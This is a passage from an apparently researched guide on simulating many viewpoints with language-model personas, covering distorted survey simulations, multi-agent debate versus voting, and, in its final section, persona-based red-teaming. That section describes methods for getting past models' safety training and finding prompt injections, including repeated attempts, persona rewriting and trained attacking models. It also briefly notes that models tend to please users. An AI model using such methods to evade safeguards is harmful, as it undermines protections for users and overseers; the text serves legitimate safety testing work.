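Wang and colleagues also found that the models flattened groups, making their members too similar. For each question and group, they collected 100 answers from every model and sorted them into five categories, mostly using GPT-3.5. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. The models' answers about being non-binary often described the same difficulty, having one's pronouns ignored, while real participants raised complications such as using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its ideas were still less varied than people's.

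Replacing the label "Black man" with a name common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought a persona's answers closer to those of real Black participants. Using names worked less well for White personas, and many identities, such as having a disability, can't be inferred from a name.

The problem persisted after these early models. Penn State reports a later comparison of real people with more than 1,500 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. The personas described themselves in more stereotyped language than people with similar backgrounds did, and they overemphasised race.

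### Differences that are too large

Personas that understate the variety of views within each group can exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. If every persona gives its group's most common answer, the simulated figures are 100% and 0%. The gap grows from 10 points to 100, but if the groups are equally large, the overall average is still correct at 50%.

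In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured such errors in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For comparison, they built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, giving one answer per persona | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
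|---|---|---|
| Individual answers the lookup table got right | 59% | 39% |
| Individual answers the model got right | 56% | 24% |
| Typical gap between groups, relative to the real gap | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Cases where the model picked the wrong group as the most extreme | 50% | 72% |

No model beat the lookup table on either survey. But when the models estimated the probability of each answer for a profile, their overall distributions were close to the real ones, especially on the American survey. A builder who checked only those overall distributions would have approved the panel.

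The simulated answers sometimes showed large differences between groups that barely exist among real people. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulated answers. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than five points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for people's welfare, while the simulated groups differed by 74. A company that used this panel to decide which customers to target could build a campaign around a division that barely exists.

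Some of the smaller exaggerations may be noise. Chen and colleagues calculated the real gaps from the full surveys but the simulated ones from about 100 respondents per question. When groups are that small, chance tends to inflate the largest gap between them. Even if answers had nothing to do with politics, seven political groups would appear to explain about 6% of the variation among 100 answers. A larger panel would remove this noise, but chance can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 67%.

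Using a more capable model did not help, as Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the role of demographics more than Haiku 4.5 did. Asking for probabilities instead of one answer did not fix this either, so the loss of variety within groups is probably not the only cause. Xiao and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in personality, where personas with "high" and "low" traits differed too much.

Errors can also concentrate in the groups for which a builder has the least data. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without personas on the American part of the World Values Survey, using two smaller models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. Personas brought no clear improvement overall. Accuracy changed little on most questions but fell sharply for a few questions and underrepresented groups.

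The builder should test the panel on the kind of figure it will report, since success with one kind does not carry over to another. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, found that a prompt can match more individual answers while making the overall distribution less accurate.

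### Rare and common views that look equal

A builder can also create a distortion on purpose and then forget about it. A panel meant to find every position often has the same number of personas for each, so the number of answers on each side reflects the builder's plan and not public opinion.

Suppose a panel has ten personas for each of ten positions, one of which only 1% of people hold. The rare view makes up ten of the 100 answers. If someone reads the panel as a poll, the 95% interval for that view runs from 4% to 16%. With 100 personas per position, the interval narrows to 8–12%, which looks more convincing, but the estimate is still about ten times too high.

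Journalists call a similar mistake false balance: giving two sides equal space when their support or evidence is very unequal. Simulated viewpoints make it easy to miss, because a model can argue for a view that almost nobody holds as fluently as for a common one. Letting personas answer freely does not solve the problem, because the model's distortions then determine how often each view appears.

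The simplest remedy is to list the positions without counts and put the share from a real survey beside each one. If the builder needs totals, they can weight each answer by its position's real share divided by that position's share of the panel. In the example, the rare view's weight is 1% divided by 10%, so each answer expressing it counts as a tenth of an answer.

If no survey exists, the builder can ask a model directly what share of people hold each view. Jang and colleagues found this more accurate than counting personas' answers, even when the personas matched the real respondents' demographics. But the direct estimate still put an average of 22 out of every 100 answers on the wrong option, which is far too inaccurate to distinguish a view that 1% of people hold from one that 10% hold. Without a survey, it is more accurate to say that nobody knows how common the view is.

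### When simulated answers are good enough

Anthis and colleagues defend simulation as a research method. They accept that today's models give answers that are too uniform, misrepresent some groups and tend to please the user. They also accept that a model may match people's answers for different reasons than people have, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. But they argue that researchers have tried only a small fraction of the available remedies, such as prompts with much more personal information and training on social science data.

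Their best evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjustment for measurement error, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.91, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people.

This result could occur even if the simulated answers were far off. If simulated support for a policy is 20 points too high both with and without a message, the error cancels when the two are compared, just as a constant error does in a comparison between countries. The estimated effects could also be the wrong size, because a model that doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a model can predict which of several messages will work best than that it can measure opinion.

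Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people and gave a model each person's transcript. The model predicted each person's survey answers 85% as accurately as that person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Demographic personas are usually much less accurate, but this method requires interviewing each person first.

Anthis and colleagues conclude that simulation is ready for pilot studies, which test a method before the main study, and for exploratory work, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding a false one. A mistake does little harm here because research with people comes afterwards.

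One of their suggested uses, estimating the size of an effect from pilots, needs more care because *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) finds that simulated answers vary too little, which makes effects look too large. Researchers often measure an effect as the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If the standard deviation of simulated answers is half that of real ones, the same difference looks twice as large. The number of participants a study needs falls with the square of this figure, so the researcher would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

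Taken together, the defence and the failures suggest four conditions for relying on a simulated result:

- Someone has tested the same model and prompt on the same kind of question, using human results from after the model's training.
- The test measured what the panel will report, whether that is an overall share, a difference between groups or the answers of individuals.
- The researchers recorded their predictions before they saw the human results, so that failures count as well as successes.
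- A mistake would be cheap, or someone will check the result with real people before acting on it.

If a panel does not meet these conditions, real answers can correct its results. In a simple version, a builder surveys 200 people and simulates each person's answer. If 61% of the simulated answers and 41% of the real ones favour a policy, the model overstates support by 20 points. The builder then subtracts 20 points from the result of the larger simulated panel.

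Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested corrections of this general kind on two surveys about nutrition, politics and economics (*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, 2025). Simulation alone had a bias of 24% to 86%, and the correction reduced it to below 5%. They also found that a builder with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for training the model.

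Real answers can also help before the simulation. Bang and colleagues found that leading models became substantially more accurate when the prompt included real answers from the same survey. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) combines real and simulated answers in a third way. It adds simulated answers to a human sample, gives them less weight, and chooses their number and weight so that the confidence interval remains valid.

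Simulated answers help only modestly after such a correction. In Krsteski and colleagues' tests, adding them increased the effective size of the human sample by at most 14%. At that rate, a survey of 200 people becomes as informative as one of 228, however many thousands of simulated answers the builder adds.

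## Deciding whether the simulated viewpoints should debate

A builder might let panel members debate either to reach a better answer or to bring out a wider range of positions. Most experiments have tested only the first use, on questions with a right answer, and their results may not carry over to the second. Agreement among members can be a good sign when the goal is a better answer, but it defeats the purpose of bringing out a wider range of positions.

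### How a debate works

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used a common procedure with five copies of a model:

1. Each copy answers the question without seeing the others' answers.
2. The software sends every copy the question again, along with the answers from the previous round.
3. Each copy keeps or revises its answer. All five do this at the same time.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
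5. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

In some versions, each copy reads only a few of the others' answers, or a central copy merges them. If the builder stops after step 1 and counts the answers, the result is a simple vote.

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven sets of questions, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, a single Qwen answer was right 72% of the time, the best of nine versions of debate 74%, and a simple vote 77%. For Llama, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time, while a debate in which every copy read all the others' answers was right 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after three.

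Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, likewise found that five debate methods did not consistently beat simpler single-model methods on nine benchmarks.

### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model of belief. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, each copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer.

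Suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. On average, three copies give the right answer and two the wrong one. Adding these answers to the weights gives 6 and 4, so the chance of a right answer is still 60%. If four copies happen to be right, it rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. These changes balance out on average. The chance of a right answer is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

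Voting improves the chance of a right answer. If the five copies vote before debating, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they vote after one exchange, the figure is about 67%, because an unlucky first round now misleads all of them. Choi and colleagues also prove that if the right answer is the most likely one, a large enough vote almost always picks it, even if each copy gives it less than half the time.

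The martingale result depends on three assumptions:

- The question has a fixed list of possible answers, and all copies start with the same beliefs.
- Copies count one another's answers but do not judge the reasons for them.
- Every answer has the same influence.

The second assumption is the least realistic, because a model can sometimes spot a mistake in a calculation it reads. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found evidence of this in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a study of more than 5,500 debate and comparison runs with 23 open models. Members corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%, so debate made the average member more accurate.

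Even so, debate did not beat voting when both methods used the same number of answers. Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three members, which produces nine answers, with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. Across four sets of questions, the debate was right 84.4% of the time and the vote 84.8%, compared with 80.4% for a single answer. The debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because members reread one another's answers. Choi and colleagues' practical conclusion is therefore better supported than their description of how members change their answers.

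### Changing the starting answers or their influence

Two replies from 2026 change the procedure to give debate a better chance of helping. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the starting answers more varied by sampling ten answers to each question and picking five that included as many different ones as possible. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

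Debates that started this way beat a simple vote on most tests, but not on MMLU, a broad exam, where debate with Qwen scored 74.3% and the vote scored 76.4%. This is possibly because choosing varied answers reduces the share of a right answer that is already common. If eight of ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the chosen five include both wrong ones, and the right answer's share falls from 80% to 60%. Part of the improvement on other tests may come from sampling ten answers instead of five.

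Across 26,624 debates per model, the natural variety in starting answers, measured by the number of different answers, correlated only weakly with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

Zhu and colleagues also had each member state its confidence from 0 to 10. They prove that debate raises the expected chance of a right answer if members give more weight to more confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. In the earlier example, suppose each right answer adds 2 to a weight and each wrong one adds 1. Three right answers and two wrong ones then change the weights from 3 and 2 to 9 and 4, so the chance of being right rises from 60% to 69%.

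Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence more accurately and to consider other members' confidence. With both changes, Qwen scored 36.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions not used in the training, compared with 33.5% for a vote. Llama scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for a vote. This method has no obvious equivalent for values. There is no answer key to check confidence against, so a persona that merely sounded certain would gain influence.

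The other reply, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' *Hear Both Sides* (2026), changes what members read. Before each exchange, another model selects the answers that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the software passes them to members word for word. Members also see the previous vote and a score for how uncertain each answer was. On four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this method beat a simple vote by an average of 1.1 to 5.9 percentage points across six tests.

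The idea suits a panel on values, where minority positions need protection, but the evidence for that use is weak. In the test most relevant to values, models predicted which responses people prefer. The method beat the vote by 0.6 to 2.3 points with three models but lost by 4.7 points with Falcon3-7B.

### Two varied members against 16 identical ones

Members added to a debate, like those added to a vote, may contribute little that is new. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of information.

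They start from a limit that the question sets on how much information a group can supply about the right answer, however many members the group has. If four answers are equally likely, the limit is two bits, the amount of information in the answers to two well-chosen yes-or-no questions. They write this limit as H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once the group knows the question X.

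The limit is the same for every group, so what matters is how quickly a group approaches it. An answer brings a group closer only if it contains something that earlier answers did not. Yang and colleagues call each independent source of such information an effective channel. In their simplified model, each channel removes a fraction α of the remaining uncertainty, so the share left after *K* channels is at most

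(1 − α)ᴷ

If α is 0.3, up to 70% of the uncertainty remains after one channel, up to 24% after four and up to 6% after eight. Ten members who reason the same way still count as one channel.

Yang and colleagues estimate the number of channels without an answer key by comparing the embeddings of the members' answers. Identical answers count as one channel, and completely unrelated answers count as one channel each. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 channels.

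The tested groups had 2 to 16 members and used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows how many members each kind of group needed to match a group of 16 identical members. The last two columns give results for votes on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Group | Members needed, voting | Members needed, debating | Effective channels | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
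| Identical members | 16 | 16 | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Different personas | 8 | 12 | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 2 | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Two members with different models and personas were slightly more accurate than 16 identical ones, both when voting (67.7% versus 65.3%) and when debating (67.9% versus 65.5%). The figures for identical members are averages over the three models, so 16 copies of the best model might still match or beat the varied pair.

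The table also shows that more measured variety does not always mean more accuracy. Personas increased the number of effective channels more than different models did, but they barely improved accuracy on ARC. Embeddings register any difference in meaning, whether or not it helps answer the question.

Ferreira and colleagues found that personas made debates less accurate. The choice of personas may explain why this conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding. Yang and colleagues used roles that suited the task, such as an expert mathematician, while Ferreira and colleagues used deliberately strange ones, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Very similar personas reduced accuracy the most, which suggests that unsuitable roles were a bigger problem than varied ones.

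Both studies found that mixed groups do not need to debate to benefit from their variety. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the best varied groups reached 76.9% accuracy by voting and 77.4% by debating. Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three different models debate. On average, the teams were one percentage point less accurate than a vote among nine separate answers from the same models, and a team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were.

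### More members or more rounds

Studies disagree about whether larger or longer debates help, but much of the disagreement comes from what they measured.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 13 question sets, six of which included images. Adding members to a debate generally improved accuracy, while adding rounds helped little. Members often reinforced one another's mistakes, and the final step often overlooked good reasoning from earlier in the debate.

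The style of debate mattered more. In cooperative debates, members shared answers and looked for agreement. On the text questions, these debates beat a vote among five separate answers with four of the five models, but never by more than 1.3 points on average. In adversarial debates, where one member had to oppose another, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 60.1%, compared with 66.2% for a single answer. Forced opposition lowers accuracy when one side is wrong, but it may be useful when the builder wants objections to a moral or political position.

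*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on yes-or-no questions about Japanese law, varying the number of members and rounds. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose slightly with more members but fell with more rounds, as members repeated and confirmed one another's errors. Qwen3-8B also did better when members voted after discussion than when they had to agree, but the reverse was true for a 30-billion-parameter model. Each of the three question sets had only 73 to 109 items, so small differences are uncertain.

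Ferreira and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over three more exchanges. On common-sense questions, accuracy peaked at 81.0% after one exchange and ended at 78.6%.

The results are different for open-ended work. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used tasks that included proposing research ideas and solving practical problems with a few household objects. A judge model picked the best answer from each debate, and a second model scored its quality out of 100. To measure variety, they ran five separate debates on the same request and rated how much the five chosen answers differed, from 1 (identical) to 5 (unrelated).

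| Qwen3-8B | Quality, research ideas | Variety, research ideas | Quality, practical problems | Variety, practical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, 1 round | 69.9 | 2.54 | 67.5 | 1.50 |
| 5 members, 2 rounds | 74.0 | 2.47 | 76.3 | 1.48 |
| 5 members, 5 rounds | 78.0 | 2.38 | 79.4 | 1.40 |
| 3 members, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 2.54 | 75.1 | 1.50 |
| 7 members, 2 rounds | 74.4 | 2.42 | 76.6 | 1.46 |

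More rounds clearly improved quality, and more members improved it slightly. Both reduced variety, though only by 3% to 7% across the ranges tested.

These results fit together if adding members and adding rounds have different effects. When a question has a right answer, an extra member works like an extra independent vote, while an extra round only lets existing members correct their answers, and there is little left to correct once they have seen the best available argument. An essay or plan has no single right answer, so members can keep revising it each round. But as they revise, they also take ideas from each other, which makes their answers more alike.

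These experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and open models much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument, but they may also have fewer mistakes to correct.

### What happens to the range of positions

A panel builder can read every member's answer, not just the one the judge picks, so variety between separate debates is only an indirect guide. But the study of creative tasks also found that members' answers grew more similar with each round. Members with different professions, such as economist and lawyer, started further apart than members without professions but converged at a similar rate. This matches Yao's finding that discussion weakens the effect of personas. People converge too, as Lorenz and colleagues' students did when they saw one another's estimates.

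Rare positions can disappear even if debate favours no side. Suppose one of ten members holds a rare view, and in each round every member copies the answer of a randomly chosen member, possibly its own. The expected number of members with the rare view stays at one, just as expected correctness stays the same in Choi and colleagues' model. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the view disappears in the first round because nobody, including its holder, copies it. If the copying continues until all ten agree, the rare view disappears 90% of the time. Real models don't copy at random, and they can produce a lost position again, but if they lean towards the majority, the rare view is even more likely to disappear.

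A different design can preserve more variety. Nguyen and colleagues give each member a fixed way of thinking, such as analytical, emotional or practical, and repeat it in the prompt every round. They show each member only the two answers least like its own. On argumentative essays with Qwen3-8B, variety was 2.24, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary debate and 1.52 for single answers. Quality was also slightly higher than in an ordinary debate (82.8 versus 80.6).

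In a check on 40 requests across the four tasks, people judged this version's answers more varied 35 times. They were almost evenly split on quality, with 21 ties. Nguyen and colleagues describe cases in which the extra variety made an answer less relevant or caused it to break the rules of the task.

### Adding a debate to a panel on values

None of these experiments measured value coverage before and after a debate. Until one does, the safest approach is to collect the positions first and treat the debate as a second, separate output:

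1. Collect every member's answer separately and save it unchanged. Use these answers to measure coverage and to make any estimates of public opinion.
2. List the different positions, and show each member the ones least like its own.
3. Ask for the strongest objection to each of these positions, and a reply to the strongest objection to the member's own. Tell members that they do not need to agree.
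4. Stop after one exchange unless a test shows that another adds useful reasons.
5. Save the debate separately, and record any new reasons and any positions that members abandoned.

The share of members on each side after the debate partly reflects which positions were common at the start and which ones the model produced the most fluent arguments for, so it is not a better estimate of public opinion than the share before the debate.

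The builder should also check for empty answers. A long debate can exceed a model's limit on how much text it can process at once. Ferreira and colleagues found that some models then returned nothing, and the scoring software counted these empty answers as wrong. In one case, accuracy was 24% with a small limit and 82% with a large one.

A debate may add better arguments, and the best evidence comes from the essays. Nguyen and colleagues had a judge model score them for persuasiveness, originality and logic. With Qwen3-8B, the best of five separate essays scored 74.2 on average, and essays from an ordinary debate scored 80.6. With Gemma-3-12B, the scores were 82.4 and 84.9. In a separate check covering all four tasks, the judge model agreed with the majority vote of three people in 81% of comparisons.

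Revision alone does not explain the gain, since having one member revise its own essay scored only 74.7 with Qwen. But the debate used 16 model calls per essay, compared with six for choosing among five essays, so some of the improvement may come from the extra calls. Better essays are also not evidence that a debate finds objections the separate answers missed. In Yao's experiment, telling members to bring out disagreements produced many more opinions, but those opinions did not differ more from one another.

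Choi and colleagues found a small hint that debate helps models predict which response people prefer. The best versions of debate were right 51% of the time with Qwen and 54% with Llama, compared with 49% and 50% for voting. Because these were the best of nine versions, chance could account for gaps of this size.

A builder can test whether a debate is useful. If ten members each write one more answer during the debate, the fair comparison is ten more separate answers, each prompted for reasons and objections. People who hold the positions can read both sets without knowing which set came from the debate, and mark the reasons they recognise as their own and the objections they would want to answer. If the debate adds no more of these than the separate answers do, the builder can leave it out.

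## Using many viewpoints to search for harmful outputs

In red-teaming, one harmful answer reveals a fault even if 99 other personas failed to get one. Repetition wastes money, but it doesn't hide a rare finding the way a majority vote or an average would. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this use of red-teaming to an existence proof, because it shows that a failure is possible without measuring how common it is.

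### How the chance of finding a fault grows

Suppose each attempt has an independent chance *p* of triggering a particular fault. All *n* attempts miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of finding a fault, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of finding it. Two hundred attempts raise this to 87%, and three hundred to 95%.

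The formula also shows when using many personas helps. Suppose one persona in 100 triggers a fault every time and the others never do. A hundred attempts as one randomly chosen persona find the fault only 1% of the time, because every attempt after the first repeats the same result. One attempt each as 100 randomly chosen personas finds it 63% of the time.

However, the formula applies to one fault at a time, and using an average *p* for a whole system is misleading. Suppose a system has ten faults. For six of them, each attempt has a 1% chance of triggering the fault. No persona the attacking model can produce will trigger the other four, so the average chance is 0.6%.

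| Attempts | Faults predicted from the average | Faults actually found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

As with positions that a model never produces, more attempts cannot reach the other four faults, because their *p* is zero.

### What repeated attempts have found

An influential source for such curves is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which measured the share of mathematics and programming problems that models solved at least once in up to 10,000 attempts at each. On a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

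Some curves stayed at zero because all the models in the Pythia family failed every programming-contest problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. This does not prove that *p* was zero, since a fault with a 0.03% chance per attempt would also be missed in all 10,000 attempts about 5% of the time. The difference between zero and such a small chance hardly matters to someone with a limited budget.

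Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a success. In tests by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of harder mathematics problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. But when they used majority voting or a scoring model to pick the answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Red-teaming likewise needs a judge that can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

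Later work found similar curves for attempts to get past a model's safety training. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the average success rate rises much more slowly than the formula seems to predict. Each problem or harmful request follows the formula, but a few have a tiny *p*. If a request has a *p* of one in 100,000, 10,000 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average curve follows a clean power law, so a forecast that extends the curve far beyond the attempts already made is uncertain.

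Giving methods different numbers of attempts can also create a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first could succeed with any of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one. With 392 attempts, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed on 98% of requests.

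They then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study, which used a different judge, reported 31% for single attempts at the same requests and 88% for the best of 17 more elaborate methods. A persona panel therefore needs to be compared with the same number of plain, repeated attempts.

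### How personas change test prompts

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method in which a model rewrites harmful requests by category of harm and style of attack. With a persona, the model also takes on someone's background, vocabulary and motives.

The tests used two kinds of persona. "Experts", such as a political strategist, had skills and goals suited to an attack, while "users", such as a yoga instructor, had ordinary lives. Some tests used four personas written by hand. In others, a model invented a new persona for each request, scored how well it suited the request, and kept it if its score was at least as high as the current persona's.

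The September 2025 study used GPT-4o to write the prompts, answer them and judge the answers. For the May 2026 follow-up, Deng and colleagues tested six target models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen2.5 models. The diversity score in the table is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success, six models | Diversity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
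| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Newly invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Newly invented users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

Success and diversity sometimes moved in opposite directions. On GPT-4o, the historical revisionist more than doubled the success rate but made the prompts more alike. Across the six models, the yoga instructor made the prompts more varied but slightly less successful. Inventing new experts avoided the trade-off, probably because 200 different personas do not all use the same vocabulary.

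In the follow-up, Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives raise attack success while its everyday circumstances raise diversity. The results fit this idea but do not test it, because the expert and user personas differed in many ways. An expert's description also serves partly as an instruction on how to attack.

The diversity score has a more basic limit. It compares words, and prompts with different words can exploit the same weakness. The historical revisionist persona may be an example. Deng and colleagues think it succeeded by moving requests into the past, which was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. Each method produced 2,000 prompts, so a 28% success rate means about 560 successes, compared with about 220 without a persona. Neither study counted how many distinct weaknesses these successes revealed.

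### Writing more personas or revising prompts

The follow-up also included a study of 11 professionals who test AI systems. They spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 using preset attack categories, and 30 writing their own personas and editing the prompts a model generated from them.

People who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote more personas than anyone else, made three edits and never succeeded.

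These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only 11 people. The 95% interval for the second correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.14. Writing a new persona also left less time for editing, and some people may have written new personas because their prompts kept failing. Everyone used the persona tool after practising with the other two methods.

Revision also worked better in a larger automated experiment. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a conversation, or in material such as a web page, to make a model disobey its proper instructions. Before training it, they tested an ordinary attacking model and found that, with the same number of queries to the target, revising an attack after seeing each response worked better than making separate attempts,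 especially with many queries.

In a search, members should see one another's work, because a failed attempt can show what nearly worked. When their answers will be averaged, they should answer independently. A sensible plan for a search is to start from several different personas, then use much of the budget to revise the prompts they produce.

Personas may also help people think of attacks. Participants said the tool suggested directions they would not have tried. Participants who wrote as themselves were more reluctant to escalate harmful requests than those who wrote as an invented character.

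### Different viewpoints or different jobs

The strongest-looking evidence that personas find different faults comes from software testing. In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, Hachalli Karanam and Kennady (2025) had nine personas test web applications, mainly an online shop the researchers had built. For each persona, a committee of three model instances looked at the screen, proposed actions and voted on what to do next. Only about 12% of the bugs were found by more than one persona.

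Much of this probably reflects the jobs the personas were given. The attacker persona had instructions to look for particular security holes, and the accessibility tester had instructions to check keyboard navigation, labels and colour contrast. The security personas found most of the security bugs, while the accessibility and user-research personas found most of the problems with navigation and error messages. Nine identical testers might have got the same results by dividing a checklist among themselves.

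Low overlap can also come from an incomplete search. Suppose nine identical testers each have an independent 3% chance of finding any given bug. Together they find about 24% of the bugs, and only about 12% of those are found by more than one tester. The same overlap can therefore occur without any difference in viewpoint, with about three quarters of the bugs still undiscovered.

Hachalli Karanam and Kennady did not run one persona nine times for comparison. A fuller test would compare personas with assigned goals, personas without goals, goals without personas, and neither. If testing with goals alone finds as many distinct bugs as testing with both, the builder can skip the personas and write a better list of goals.

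One part of their study used 20 planted bugs, so the total was known. A single model missed five, while committees of three missed two and raised fewer false alarms. This supports using several members, which costs about three times as much, but it does not show that personas caused the improvement.

### People and automated attackers

In some tests, automated attackers now reach set goals more often than people do. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges run by their company, Dreadnode. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts at it, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

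The users chose their own methods, so those who automated may have been more skilled or persistent. Working by hand was also faster on some challenges that required creative reasoning, often about five times faster. The automation consisted of programs that users wrote or ran, not panels of personas.

In the same data, persistence made a large difference. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Users averaged about 32 attempts per challenge, and the repeated-search formula gives a 47% chance of success for that many attempts. The close match is partly luck, since the success rate per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest.

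Opinion on whether people or automated methods are better at attacking models has shifted quickly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) stated that people consistently outperformed automated methods in tests of leading models. By July 2026, GPT-Red had found more successful attacks against GPT-5.1 than human red-teamers had on scenarios from a 2025 competition. GPT-5.5, without special training or access to the target, roughly matched the human red-teamers.

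These tests set the goals in advance, so they measure how often an attacker reaches a known kind of failure and give little evidence about who would think of a new one. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that people often miss effective inputs that look unnatural, and that automated methods had missed some strategies that people discovered, such as spreading an attack over several turns of conversation.

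### Many successes from one weakness

An attacking model that learns from its successful attacks tends to repeat them. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model by rewarding success but not variety. In each round, the model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of attacks for the same goal, before and after training.

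After 12 rounds against an unchanging target, the attacks retained only 50% of their original spread. When the target also learned to resist, they retained 89% after 12 rounds, though they still narrowed later. The successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, and new attacks worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often when they resembled earlier successes than when they resembled failures. Tava ran each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

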